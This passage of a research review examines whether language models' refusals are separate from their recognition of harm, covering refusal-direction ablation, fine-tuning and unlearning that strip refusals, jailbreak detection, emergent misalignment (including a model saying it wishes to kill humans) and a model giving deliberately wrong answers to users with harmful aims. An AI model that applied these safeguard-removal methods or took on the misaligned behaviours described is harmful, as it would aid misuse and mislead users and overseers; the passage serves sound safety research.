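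A different experiment gives the test some support in a closely related Llama model. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used the reply-inversion question on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered with a separate direction for each of 11 categories of harm, after subtracting whatever it shared with harm in general, whereas the original test used a general harmfulness direction.

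Within each model, all 11 directions had the same length, but only some made the model answer that a harmless request could cause harm. The directions for hate and harassment and for adult content had the largest effects in all three models, and several others had almost none. The ranking was similar across models, with a correlation of 0.97 between Gemma and Llama. If any sufficiently large change to the activations could change the answer in Llama-3-8B, all the directions should have worked about equally well.

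Park and colleagues also found cases where steering affected harm judgments and refusals differently. In Qwen, the hate and harassment direction raised the share of "Certainly" answers in the harm test by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0 percent of harmless requests. The illegal-activity direction raised "Certainly" answers by only 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1 percent of harmless requests. The team steered more tokens in the refusal test than in the harm test, including the template tokens, so a narrower intervention doesn't explain the low refusal rate.

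These cases are exceptions, however. In each model, the directions that most increased harm judgments also tended to cause the most refusals, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94. We would expect this if refusal usually, but not always, depends on the model's judgment of harm. Correlations this high would be surprising if judgment and refusal were unrelated.

In Sarvam-30B, Kompella and Mahajan found that harmful and harmless requests differ most at layer 9, where their averages are a little under one standard deviation apart. The change that accompanies refusal is small at that layer and grows about sixfold between layers 11 and 18. At every layer, this change is almost perpendicular to the harm direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10. Harm recognition therefore seems to come before the model writes its refusal and to use a different part of activation space.

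But recognizing harm didn't reliably lead to refusal in that model. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction once, at layer 10, its effect on refusal words faded before the output. Zhao and colleagues had caused refusals by steering along harmfulness. The results could differ because of the model, or because of the strength and placement of the steering. Adding the direction only once is also a fairly weak test, since a model may normally build up the signal over several layers.

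### After training a model to comply

Someone with access to a model's weights can also remove refusals by training the model further on examples in which the assistant complies with harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues, who call this adversarial fine-tuning, trained models this way and then measured the harm scores again. The models had learned to accept harmful requests, but their internal representation of those requests as harmful had barely changed.

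It makes sense that the harm signal would survive this kind of fine-tuning, which rewards the model for certain replies. The model can learn to give those replies by changing how it responds to the signal, without losing its ability to recognize harm. The representation may even remain useful, since a model still has to understand a dangerous subject to write about it. The result shows that a model's compliance with a harmful request is poor evidence that it fails to recognize the harm. It is weaker evidence that the model's judgment of harm is hard to damage, because the training did not target that judgment.

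On their project page, Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning had little effect on the models' beliefs about refusal as well as harm. If that is right, it complicates their account, because the activation at the end of the prompt, which is supposed to track whether the model will refuse, would still indicate refusal in a model that has mostly stopped refusing. Fine-tuning would then have disconnected that activation from the model's response. The paper's abstract makes a safer claim, which covers only beliefs about harm.

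Zhao and colleagues suggest that the separation might also help explain emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad behavior in one area starts to behave badly in others. Refusal directions are similar across kinds of harm, while harmfulness directions vary more from one category to another. Training a model to accept one kind of harmful request could therefore weaken a refusal signal that protects against every kind. They leave this hypothesis for future work. It would explain a general loss of refusals better than it would explain why a model starts to volunteer harmful advice, since a weaker refusal signal would not cause the model to bring up harm unprompted.

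### A detector built on the harm signal

If a model registers harm even when it fails to refuse, another program could use that signal to intervene. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether its activations lie closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. A developer could use it to cut off a reply when the request looks unsafe, or to let the model answer a harmless request that it would otherwise refuse. It needs very little extra computation because the model produces the activations anyway.

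The team compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate language model trained to classify unsafe content. The test used prompts that the chat models had handled wrongly: successful jailbreaks, plain harmful requests the models had answered, and harmless requests they had refused. The jailbreaks used persuasive arguments, strings of adversarial text or prompt templates. Latent Guard did about as well as Llama Guard or better across the jailbreak methods. Its largest reported advantage was on persuasion prompts for Qwen2, where it classified 75 percent correctly, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard.

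Qwen2 complied with these prompts, but for about 75 percent of them its activations were closer to those of harmful requests. In most cases, then, persuasion seems to have stopped Qwen2 from refusing even though it still recognized the harm. In the remaining quarter, the argument may have made the request seem less harmful to the model, and a detector that relies on the model's own judgment can't catch a request that the model has misjudged.

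Latent Guard may be less accurate against attackers who know about it. The test used jailbreaks that had kept the model from refusing, and an attacker facing the detector would also have a reason to disguise the harm. The detector's accuracy also doesn't show that the harm signal affects the model's reply, because any probe would work equally well if the signal had no effect.

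## The view that a broader concern about harm drives safe behavior

A detector such as Latent Guard can use a model's harm signal even if the model itself does little with it. On another view, the model already uses that signal for much more than refusal. Recognizing harm would also affect which facts the model includes, what it warns about and which option it recommends, and refusal would only be the most visible result. Harm recognition would then be an integrated concern, meaning that it shapes many behaviors and can't be removed without disturbing them. Like "judgment", the term doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

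An integrated concern and a thin refusal gate would produce the same ordinary refusals, but the two views lead to different predictions. If a broader concern drives safe behavior:

1. Recognizing harm should change behaviors other than refusal. A model that agrees to help might leave out a dangerous detail or suggest a safer method. A thin gate would have no effect on a request that the model answers.
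2. Refusal should draw on the representations that the model uses for moral judgment, for instance when a user asks whether an act would be cruel. A gate could depend on a few cues and ignore the rest.
3. Removing refusal should damage other dispositions, such as honesty or care in giving advice. A gate should come out with little else attached.
4. Recognition should keep acting after a reply has begun, so that a model could start to help and then change course. A gate that works at the template tokens has finished before the first word.

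A model could fit only some of these predictions. Reblitz-Richardson found that Llama's refusals depend on a broad assessment of a request's moral content. Refusal-ablated models also score a few points lower on TruthfulQA, but neither result is evidence about what happens midway through a reply.

### Anthropic's case for judgment over rules

Anthropic, which develops Claude, aims for something close to an integrated concern. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior that Anthropic wants from the model, and the company uses the document in training. It compares giving a model clear rules with cultivating good values and the judgment to apply them.

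The constitution acknowledges that rules are predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make it harder for a user to talk the model into behaving badly. But rules don't cover every situation, and a model that follows them rigidly can defeat their purpose. The constitution therefore keeps a few absolute prohibitions and otherwise mostly favors judgment. According to the constitution, rules make most sense where errors would be very costly, where judgment may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation.

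One reason Askell and colleagues give is that Claude is highly capable, and people generally let experienced professionals use their judgment instead of making them follow a checklist. They also think that judgment combined with a few well-understood rules generalizes better than unexplained constraints, because even narrow training can change a model's broader picture of itself. For example, if Claude learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't serve the person, it might conclude, "I am the kind of entity that cares more about covering myself" than about the person's needs.

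The same thing could happen with refusals. A model that learns to refuse whenever a request sounds dangerous might also learn that its job is to avoid blame. If so, training that a developer meant only to block dangerous requests might change other behavior too, possibly for the worse.

The constitution states what Anthropic wants, which is not evidence that Claude works this way. Its preface says that training is difficult and that Claude's behavior might not always match the ideals, and this warning was still on Anthropic's official web page for *Claude's Constitution* in late November 2026. A model could also learn from such a document to talk about care and judgment while something much simpler controlled its refusals. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out what controls them.

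### Wrong answers for users who intend harm

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team (2025, *Circuits Updates*) studied the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, to explain a behavior that a refusal gate would not obviously produce. They wrote 129 questions with two possible answers each and paired every question with a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer. The model answered every question correctly without these statements, but with them it answered only 62 (48.1 percent) correctly and picked the wrong option for the rest.

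A model that misled the user every time would have scored zero, and 48.1 percent is about what guessing would give. The model might have misled the user on about half the questions and helped on the rest, or the harmful statement might have made its choices random.

To see which, the team examined the model's features, which are patterns of activity that each tend to respond to one recognizable thing. One feature is normally active on the correct option. It was weaker when the user had stated a harmful purpose, but in about 93 percent of cases it was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one. The model therefore still represented the right answer to most of the questions it got wrong.

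The model lost the correct answer in its attention heads. What a head copies from earlier tokens depends on how well a "query" from the current token matches a "key" from each of them. Certain heads normally match the correct option and copy its letter forward. When the user had stated a harmful purpose, a refusal feature in the query interacted with harm-detection features in the keys and weakened the match, so these heads often attended to the wrong option. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. The refusal feature hardly interacted with the feature for correct answers, so the heads seem to have attended less to whatever the model had marked as harmful, which does not require the model to plan a deception.

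The refusal feature usually activates when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative, so the team calls it "refuse and redirect". Suppressing it restored accuracy to 93 percent.

This is good evidence that recognizing harm can change more than whether a model declines. Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that refusal directions mostly promote stock refusal words, and the result also counts against extending that hypothesis to Haiku. The answers were single letters, and there is no reason to expect a signal for words like "sorry" to favor A over B.

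However, the mechanism looks less like a broad concern about harm than the behavior does. A single feature accounted for nearly all of the effect, and the researchers could disable it at one layer, so a simple mechanism may produce several kinds of behavior.

Harm detection was harder to disable. Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct option did not reliably restore the right answer. Strengthening it on the wrong option, to make that option seem more harmful, raised accuracy to 81 percent, but the researchers had to start at earlier layers and steer more of them. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may build its assessment of harm across many layers before passing it to the refusal feature. They might also have needed to suppress several harm features at once, and they note that their features don't capture everything in the model. If their first suggestion is right,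 Haiku's judgment of harm is spread across many layers but acts through a narrow control, which is partly consistent with each view.

The team found similar interactions when users list medical symptoms and the model tells them to see a doctor, and when users ask for a fake invoice and the model offers a template for a real one. The team calls this work preliminary. The base model answered all 129 questions correctly despite the harmful statements, so the behavior appeared during post-training, but the team doesn't know whether post-training created the mechanism or extended an existing one.

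### When one bad behavior spreads to others

Researchers can also test whether a model's dispositions depend on one another by training one of them to be worse and checking the rest. Jan Betley and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in the 2025 study that first reported emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned chat models on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with replies that contained security flaws. As Giordani recounts in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then gave toxic and harmful answers in conversations unrelated to code. In one example, a user asks the model to make a wish, and it replies that it wishes it could kill humans who are dangerous to it.

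Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user gave a legitimate purpose for requesting it, such as testing a security scanner. The replies in that control were identical to the ones that caused the problem, so the models must have learned something from how the reply fit the request. Giordani found a sign of this in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, where the two data sets would have pushed the weights in different and sometimes opposite directions even though they contained the same code.

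Training on bad advice can also cause misalignment beyond the subject of the advice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) extends the result to training on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and math. It reports a similar degree of misalignment from all eight, and slightly more from subtle errors than from obvious ones. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models with narrow training in medicine, finance or sports gave misaligned answers to 27 to 35 percent of prompts outside those fields.

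It is uncertain how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it uncommon in models from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also reproduced it in *An Emergent Mirage*, and found it highly sensitive to superficial properties of the training data. Standard tests can also miss the effect. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on a mix of insecure code and examples of good behavior looked normal on standard tests but gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was about coding.

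Where emergent misalignment occurs, it is good evidence that many of a model's dispositions are linked, but weaker evidence that a concern about harm links them. Wrong answers to math problems are rarely dangerous, yet the effects of training on them spread about as much as the effects of training on wrong medical advice. Both kinds of training data show an assistant failing the user, often without admitting it. In the GPT-4o replication, deception increased the most, by 23.1 percentage points, compared with 13.4 on a general test of alignment. The link may therefore be a representation of what kind of assistant the model is, much as the constitution's example suggests, with harm as only one part.

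The linked dispositions may also be easier to remove than one would expect of an integrated concern. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes evidence that different kinds of narrow training converge on one shared representation of misalignment. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) identifies a small set of parameters that contribute to this misalignment. After the researchers removed these parameters, training on a narrow bad task caused less misalignment elsewhere, and the model still learned the task. So a small mechanism can affect many kinds of harmful output and still be removed separately.

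### A refusal signal shared across subjects

In Zhao and colleagues' explanation, narrow training weakens one refusal signal that covers every kind of harm, so no broader concern is needed. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) support this fairly directly in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*. They trained Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B to stop refusing in one subject area by making the models' own refusals less likely. This method uses no examples of harmful answers, so the models couldn't have learned bad behavior by imitating them.

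When the team targeted cybersecurity in Mistral, refusals in that area fell from 67 to 6 percent. Refusals of general safety prompts fell from 94 to 64 percent, but refusals of prompts about bias barely changed. Targeting general safety had much wider effects:

| Type of prompt | Mistral refusals before | After | Qwen refusals before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety (targeted) | 94% | 37% | 98% | 18% |
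| Cybersecurity | 67% | 10% | 93% | 13% |
| Bias | 97% | 40% | 100% | 62% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 97% | 100% | 71% |
| Harmless requests | 42% | 35% | 52% | 11% |

Mushtaq and colleagues could partly predict this pattern from Mistral's activations before the training. At an early layer, the representation of safety prompts overlapped with those of all the other subjects, while that of cybersecurity prompts overlapped mainly with safety. Qwen also became much less likely to refuse harmless requests. A weaker general tendency to refuse would explain this, but so would a reduced ability to detect harm, because the model would then mistake fewer harmless requests for harmful ones.

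The team calls this emergent misalignment but measured only refusals. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats a loss of refusals and emergent misalignment as distinct failures, and a weaker refusal signal would explain only the first. The requests in the insecure-code data were ordinary programming tasks, so the models had no refusals to unlearn. A defender of the shared signal could reply that it also restrains harmful wording in the model's own answers, but then it would be much more than a thin gate that refuses requests.

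Giordani proposes a broader loss, in which training on insecure code erodes what post-training added and the model falls back toward its earlier behavior. The base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the version trained on insecure code gave similar probabilities to the reply about killing humans, while the normal chat version made that reply much less likely. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the alignment scores of misaligned models usually differed from those of the pretrained models, with some signs of a positive correlation. Even if erosion is most of the explanation, post-training would have to produce dispositions that weaken together, and there is no reason to expect that if refusal has a separate gate.

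### Knowing right from wrong and acting on it

A model may have had a concern about harm even if, after someone removes its refusal direction, it still recognizes harm but helps with harmful requests. Cases of brain damage show why this change in behavior doesn't prove that the model had only some knowledge of harm and a filter.

In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio described a man known as E.V.R., who had been happily married and successful in his profession before a brain tumor. Surgery damaged his ventromedial frontal cortex. Afterward he divorced twice and went bankrupt in predictably disastrous business ventures, even though his social knowledge was intact. His behavior after the surgery doesn't imply that he hadn't cared about his first marriage.

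Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, explains such cases by proposing that the damaged region normally links moral thinking to emotion and motivation, so people who lose it keep their moral beliefs but no longer feel moved by them. Michael Cholbi had objected that these patients might only reason hypothetically about morality, without holding any moral beliefs. Roskies replies that they give the usual answer when asked whether it is wrong to sell human beings, and that hypothetical reasoning alone can't produce that answer. If Roskies is right, the link between moral judgment and conduct can be important even though brain damage can remove it.

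In psychopathy, the concern may be missing from the start. For *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser presented 21 moral dilemmas to 14 offenders with psychopathy, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. All three groups were less willing to endorse harm that involved physical contact than harm at a distance, with no significant difference between the groups. In a separate stress test, the hormone cortisol rose in the other two groups but not in the offenders with psychopathy.

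The title is stronger than the evidence. With 14 people, a study can easily miss a moderate difference, and on four of the dilemmas the psychopathic group endorsed the harmful act 20 to 40 percentage points more often. Participants also answered "Would you...?" questions, which are arguably as much about conduct as about right and wrong. The distinction may matter, since *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) found differences in what people would choose but not in how they judged.

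Moral judgment in psychopathy may not be entirely normal. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, found clear impairments in judgments about frightening people but hardly any in judgments about physically hurting them. A study reviewed in *Beyond Trolleyology* suggests that people with more psychopathic traits differ both in their personal standards and in their understanding of what society considers wrong.

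E.V.R. and an offender with psychopathy may both know how they ought to behave and fail to do it, but E.V.R. changed after an injury, while the offender may have always been that way. Similarly, a refusal-ablated model that recognizes harm and helps anyway could have lost a concern about harm through the ablation or never had one, so its behavior afterward can't settle what the original model was like.

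Neither comparison is a good guide to which history is more likely for a model. E.V.R.'s earlier years of unscripted choices are evidence that he once acted on what he knew. A chat model's earlier good behavior is weaker evidence, because it is largely what its developers rewarded and a thin gate could have produced much of it. Psychopathy is a lasting pattern of personality, while ablation changes a finished model in a moment. Cima and colleagues could also check for emotional responses by measuring cortisol, which a model doesn't have.

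People and models also learn about harm differently. According to Roskies, damage to the ventromedial cortex early in life prevents people from learning moral concepts, which suggests that people need a working link to motivation to acquire moral knowledge. A base model learns about harm before any refusal training, so its knowledge doesn't show that it ever had a concern about harm.

The damage also occurs differently. Arditi and colleagues chose their direction partly because removing it disturbed little else, whereas a tumor damages tissue regardless of how that tissue affects moral conduct. E.V.R.'s injury affected both his marriage and his business decisions, so a model that lost only its refusals would be a poorer match for him than one that also became less honest or more careless with the people it advised.

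## The view that the separation partly reflects how it is measured

Much of the evidence for separate harm and refusal signals depends on comparing two directions. Researchers usually measure the harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and the refusal direction at a post-instruction token, so the angle between them could partly reflect the choice of tokens. A skeptic can therefore accept all the measurements and still doubt that the model has two mechanisms.

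### One judgment stored in two places

Suppose a model computes a single number for each request, 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't. At the last instruction token, the model stores this number along the direction (1, 0). An attention head then copies the number to a post-instruction token. Heads transform what they copy, so the number might be stored there along (0, 1). Difference-in-means would then find (1, 0) at the instruction token and (0, 1) at the post-instruction token. The cosine similarity of these directions would be 0, even though the model computed only one number.

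If later layers use only the second copy to decide whether to refuse, ablating its direction, (0, 1), stops refusals but leaves the first copy readable. This simple model reproduces two of the main findings, nearly perpendicular directions and a harm signal that remains when refusals stop, even though its refusal signal is just a copy of its judgment of harm.

### Harm directions 73° apart

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, measured how much the choice of tokens matters. In four chat models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, the study compared two ways of summarizing the same prompts at the same layer. One used only the last token of the template, as in the usual method for finding the refusal direction. The other, max-pooling, took each coordinate's largest value across the request's tokens. For a request with two tokens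 and activations (3, 1) and (1, 4), max-pooling gives (3, 4), which matches neither token.

Both methods contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones, but they produced directions about 73° apart on average. Each direction still classified requests well using the other method's activations, scoring a random harmful request above a random harmless one at least 91 percent of the time.

The cosine of 73° is about 0.29. If both directions have length 1, ablating one removes a component of length 0.29 from the other and leaves

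√(1 − 0.29²) ≈ 0.96

or about 96 percent of its length. In the four models, Llorente-Saguer found that removing the last-token direction left 89 to 98 percent of the length of the max-pooled difference between harmful and harmless requests.

Directions this different can both classify requests well if the harmful and harmless groups are far enough apart. Suppose the groups' averages are 10 standard deviations apart along one direction. Along another direction 73° away, the gap is still 2.9 standard deviations if the spread is the same. If the distributions are bell-shaped, a random harmful request would then score higher than a random harmless one about 98 percent of the time.

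This kind of score can also be nearly the same for two directions that carry somewhat different information. Llorente-Saguer compared three ways of fitting a harm direction, which all scored between 0.96 and 0.98. When each was limited to wrongly flagging 1 percent of harmless requests, they caught 61, 71 and 80 percent of the harmful ones.

Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2, an angle of about 84°. If two measurements of harm can be 73° apart, then 84° is weak evidence for two mechanisms. Chua and colleagues also found that the angle changes from layer to layer within a model.

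But the 73° result could also support the view that harm and refusal are separate. One of its two directions comes from the standard method for finding a refusal direction, so if the two are separate, we should expect a large angle. Llorente-Saguer considers the result consistent with separation but concludes that it can't show whether the model has one feature or two. It would help to repeat the comparison with a property unrelated to refusal, such as whether a request is about food or technology. If those directions were also about 73° apart, the angle would mostly reflect the method.

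### Full stops, topics and phrasing

Harmful and harmless prompts can differ in ways unrelated to harm. Many experiments take harmful prompts from the AdvBench collection and harmless ones from Alpaca. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses 450 prompts from each to find a refusal direction. In Llorente-Saguer's samples, every AdvBench prompt ended with a punctuation mark, usually a full stop, but only 0.1 percent of the Alpaca prompts did. A classifier using only the final punctuation could separate the two sets almost perfectly, so Llorente-Saguer removed that punctuation before taking any measurements.

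Llorente-Saguer stripped final punctuation from the prompts that had it; the HarmBench prompts, which are also harmful, had none. Without this step, two "harm directions" built from different collections could differ partly because of punctuation.

Phrasing is harder to remove than punctuation. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The probes exceeded 98 percent accuracy on unseen prompts from the same datasets used to train them. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95 percent on the same task.

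The team then had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests to be harmless while keeping their grammar, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8 to 37 percent of the rewritten requests as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content, the probes classified 83 to 100 percent of it as harmless. The probes had evidently learned a style of asking that is common in the harmful collections.

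These failures are stronger evidence about the probes than about the models. If harm and phrasing predict the label equally well, a probe can learn phrasing instead of harm. Better-matched prompts can show whether the model represents more than phrasing. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, used harmful and harmless requests with the same templates and similar lengths. A probe with access only to surface features scored 0.54 on these (guessing gives 0.5), while a probe on the model's internal activity scored 0.99. So some models represent a difference between harmful and harmless requests that isn't just phrasing, though a carelessly built direction may mix harm with phrasing.

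How researchers calculate a direction also affects which differences it captures. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines refusals in Qwen3-1.7B that result from a lack of knowledge rather than from harm. Difference-in-means captured the topic of a question and how current it was, while a trained probe mostly captured the opening words of the model's refusals. If this also happens with harmful requests, part of the gap between a "harm" direction and a "refusal" direction could come from calculating them with different formulas.

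### The claim that the refusal direction tracks grammar

In a 2026 forum post, an independent researcher argued that the refusal direction mostly reflects grammar and has little to do with danger. The experiment covered nine models with 82 million to 8 billion parameters. The researcher found a direction by contrasting 15 pairs of short phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course", and averaging the activations over all their tokens.

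The author then wrote 20 sets of four sentences. Each set had two requests and two statements, and one of each had a harmful subject. After accounting for the other factors, the difference between requests and statements explained 64 percent of the remaining variation along the direction. The corresponding figure for harmful and harmless subjects was 8 percent, and in 77 percent of comparisons the effect of the subject was the opposite of what the author expected. A second direction, built only from pairs of requests, also varied far more with grammar than with harm.

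Activations along a direction that represents harm can still vary mostly with grammar. Suppose that changing a statement into a request moves activations by 100 units, while changing a harmless subject into a harmful one moves them by 3. If a direction lines up perfectly with the harm change and has a cosine of 0.1 with the grammar change, the grammar change moves activations 10 units along that direction, compared with 3 for the harm change.

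A refusal signal should probably respond to grammar, because a plain statement gives the model nothing to refuse. The study also used a different method from Arditi and colleagues to find its direction, included models with no refusal training, and didn't add or remove the direction to see whether refusals changed. The results are a good reason to match requests by grammatical form, but they reveal little about the direction whose removal stops refusals.

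### Why a successful probe can mislead

In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) studied whether models represent political topics that are sensitive in China. A probe on Qwen3-8B separated 24 sensitive prompts from 24 matched ones with 100 percent accuracy at every layer tested. Another probe separated food from technology equally well. When Frank assigned the political labels at random, the probe still reached 100 percent at nearly every layer.

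Random labels can work this well because the activations have far more dimensions than there are prompts. If three dots on a sheet of paper are not in a row, a straight line can separate any one or two of them from the rest. Similarly, a probe can fit any labels for 48 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, so its accuracy on the training prompts is uninformative.

Testing on new prompts removes this freedom. Accuracy with random labels fell to about 50 percent, while accuracy with the real labels stayed between 73 and 100 percent across eight models. Holding out a whole category is an even stricter test, for example training on five political subjects and testing on a sixth. In *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), probes with real labels kept 91 to 100 percent accuracy on this test, and the controls fell to chance.

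Testing a probe on held-out categories of harmful prompt helps rule out confounds specific to one subject, but not those that run through the whole collection. If harmful prompts in every category end with a full stop and harmless ones don't, a probe that only detects full stops will pass the test. Harmful and harmless prompts still need to be matched on such features.

A probe can detect a real signal that the model doesn't need. Bosco and Srinivasan give an example from Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running memory rather than through attention. A quantity called the step size controls how much each token changes that memory. A probe on the step size detected harm with a score of 0.95 on the matched prompts. But when the researchers replaced the step size with a constant, the model refused 23 of 24 test requests, compared with 22 before. Harm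 also remained perfectly readable from the output of the same part of the network.

The model evidently could get the information another way. It may still use the step size when it is available, but being able to read harm from the step size did not show that refusal depended on it. The same could be true of the harmfulness direction at the last instruction token.

Models with similar probe accuracy can also behave differently on political topics. Frank compared four models in which probes all detected political sensitivity with about 94 to 99 percent accuracy. On questions in Chinese, Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda in 94 percent of its replies, whereas GLM-4-9B gave accurate answers in 88 percent.

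### Directions that match by construction

Measurement can also make two signals look more alike than they are. In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson measured a cosine similarity of 0.977 between the refusal and harm directions when both came from the last instruction token. Reblitz-Richardson calls this result "close to tautological". The contrasts used to find the two directions had largely overlapping prompts, so the high similarity is weak evidence that the model represents refusal and harm in nearly the same way.

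A simple case shows why. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and 5 of 100 harmless ones. If the requests it handles wrongly look like the rest of their group at this token, the refusal contrast is

(0.95 × harmful + 0.05 × harmless) − (0.05 × harmful + 0.95 × harmless) = 0.9 × (harmful − harmless)

where "harmful" and "harmless" stand for the average activations of the two groups. The refusal direction is then just a shorter version of the harm direction, with a cosine of exactly 1. The assumption is reasonable at the last instruction token, where Zhao and colleagues found that wrongly handled requests cluster by harm. The calculation would give a cosine of 1 whether or not the model had a separate refusal signal somewhere else.

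When Reblitz-Richardson took the refusal direction from the reasoning that GPT-OSS writes before it answers, its cosine with harm fell to 0.49. For the refusal signal later in the prompt, the cosine was 0.16. The cosines are not all on the same scale, because the first two come from standardized activations. Even so, harm and refusal in the same model can appear nearly identical, partly overlapping or almost completely separate, depending on the measurement.

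### What opposite effects can rule out

The best reply to the skeptic comes from experiments that change a model's behavior. The simple model with one copied judgment can produce almost any angle, but it makes definite predictions about some other results:

| Test | One judgment, copied to a second token | Separate harm and refusal signals | What experiments found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle between the directions | Can be large | Can be large | Usually large |
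| Grouping of requests the model handles wrongly | The same at both tokens | By harm at one token, by response at the other | By harm at one token, by response at the other |
| Steering when "Certainly" means harmful | Both directions push toward "Certainly" | Harmfulness pushes toward "Certainly", refusal toward "No" | Opposite effects, though not in every replication |

The skeptic can explain the grouping by assuming the second copy of the judgment is less accurate, a possibility Zhao and colleagues raise themselves. But that assumption doesn't explain the steering result, because increasing an estimate of harm, even an inaccurate one, should push the model toward "Certainly", not "No".

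Opposite effects are therefore strong evidence that the two directions don't measure one judgment, but weaker evidence that they have nothing in common. Suppose the refusal direction is (0.5, 0.87), where the first coordinate represents harm and the second a tendency to say "No". Its cosine with the harm direction is 0.5, a substantial overlap. Yet it could still push the answer toward "No" if the second coordinate affected the reply more than the first.

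The success of steering also depends on where the direction is measured. Bosco and Srinivasan tried to make Falcon-Mamba refuse jailbreak prompts. A direction measured in a block's output, before that output joined the residual stream, reduced harmful answers to 6 percent, whether they added it to the block's output or to the residual stream. A direction measured in the residual stream and added with equal strength mostly disrupted the text and produced no such reduction. A failed steering experiment may therefore reflect a poorly measured direction. Reblitz-Richardson's failure to reproduce reply inversion in Llama-3.1-8B against a random-direction control weakened the evidence that this model has a separate judgment of harm, but did not show that it lacks one.

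Differences between base models and chat models also support separation, without relying on an angle. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) separately measures how well harm can be read from the model and how strongly the model's internal state supports refusal. Harm is already readable in the base models, but the chat models' MLP layers contribute more to refusal, and more selectively for harmful prompts. Post-training may only have connected an existing judgment to a new output, but even then it would have added something beyond the judgment itself.

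### Controls that would answer the skeptic

The usual comparison takes the harmfulness and refusal directions from different tokens, so a difference between them could come from either the property or the token. A better experiment would measure both properties at both tokens. Researchers could isolate harmfulness by subtracting the model's activations on harmless requests it refuses from those on harmful requests it refuses, and isolate refusal by subtracting its activations on harmful requests it answers from those on harmful requests it refuses. If the two directions differed at the same token, the choice of token couldn't be the reason. If the harmfulness direction alone changed as much between tokens as the two directions differ in the usual comparison, that comparison would be weak evidence for separate representations.

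The prompts in each contrast should match in topic, grammar, length and final punctuation. A classifier trained only on surface features should then perform near chance, as it did for Bosco and Srinivasan. Researchers should test any probe on whole categories of harm that were left out of its training, and repeat the training with shuffled labels.

Angles between directions need a baseline from the same token, because activations vary in far fewer dimensions at some tokens than at others. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found that activations at the template token where the model commits to a reply have only about 15 effective dimensions. Unrelated directions at that token can have cosines as high as 0.41, far above the 0.012 expected if activations spread evenly through the whole space. A test of overlap should also include directions known to be related. Related moral directions overlapped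 less than the random baseline at that token, so Reblitz-Richardson discarded the overlap test there.

It also helps to calculate each direction twice, from separate halves of the prompts, to check its reliability. Reblitz-Richardson did this for refusal in OLMo-3 and found a reliability of 0.99. If two directions are both this reliable, a low cosine between them is unlikely to be due to noise, although both could still contain the same confound.

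Steering experiments should include a control that adds a random direction of the same length at the same layers and tokens as the real one. Researchers should also choose the steering strength on one set of prompts and report results on another. Questions are most useful when a judgment of harm and a tendency to refuse would lead to different answers. Reply inversion has this design, but it would be more informative if neither answer resembled a refusal.

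## Whether refusal and harmfulness are each one direction or many

Most of the experiments so far treat refusal and harmfulness as one direction each. The number of directions matters because a thin refusal gate should have a single control. If a model had several independent controls, removing one would leave the rest in place, and refusal would be harder to call thin.

Counting directions doesn't settle how many controls there are. Two perpendicular directions can operate the same control, and a single direction can combine several.

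### Searching for directions by their effects

Difference-in-means yields one direction for each pair of prompt sets, so it can't show how many other directions would also work. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead searched for directions by their effects. They started from a random direction and adjusted it with gradient descent, repeatedly making the small change that most improved a score. A direction scored well if removing it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it left answers to harmless requests unchanged.

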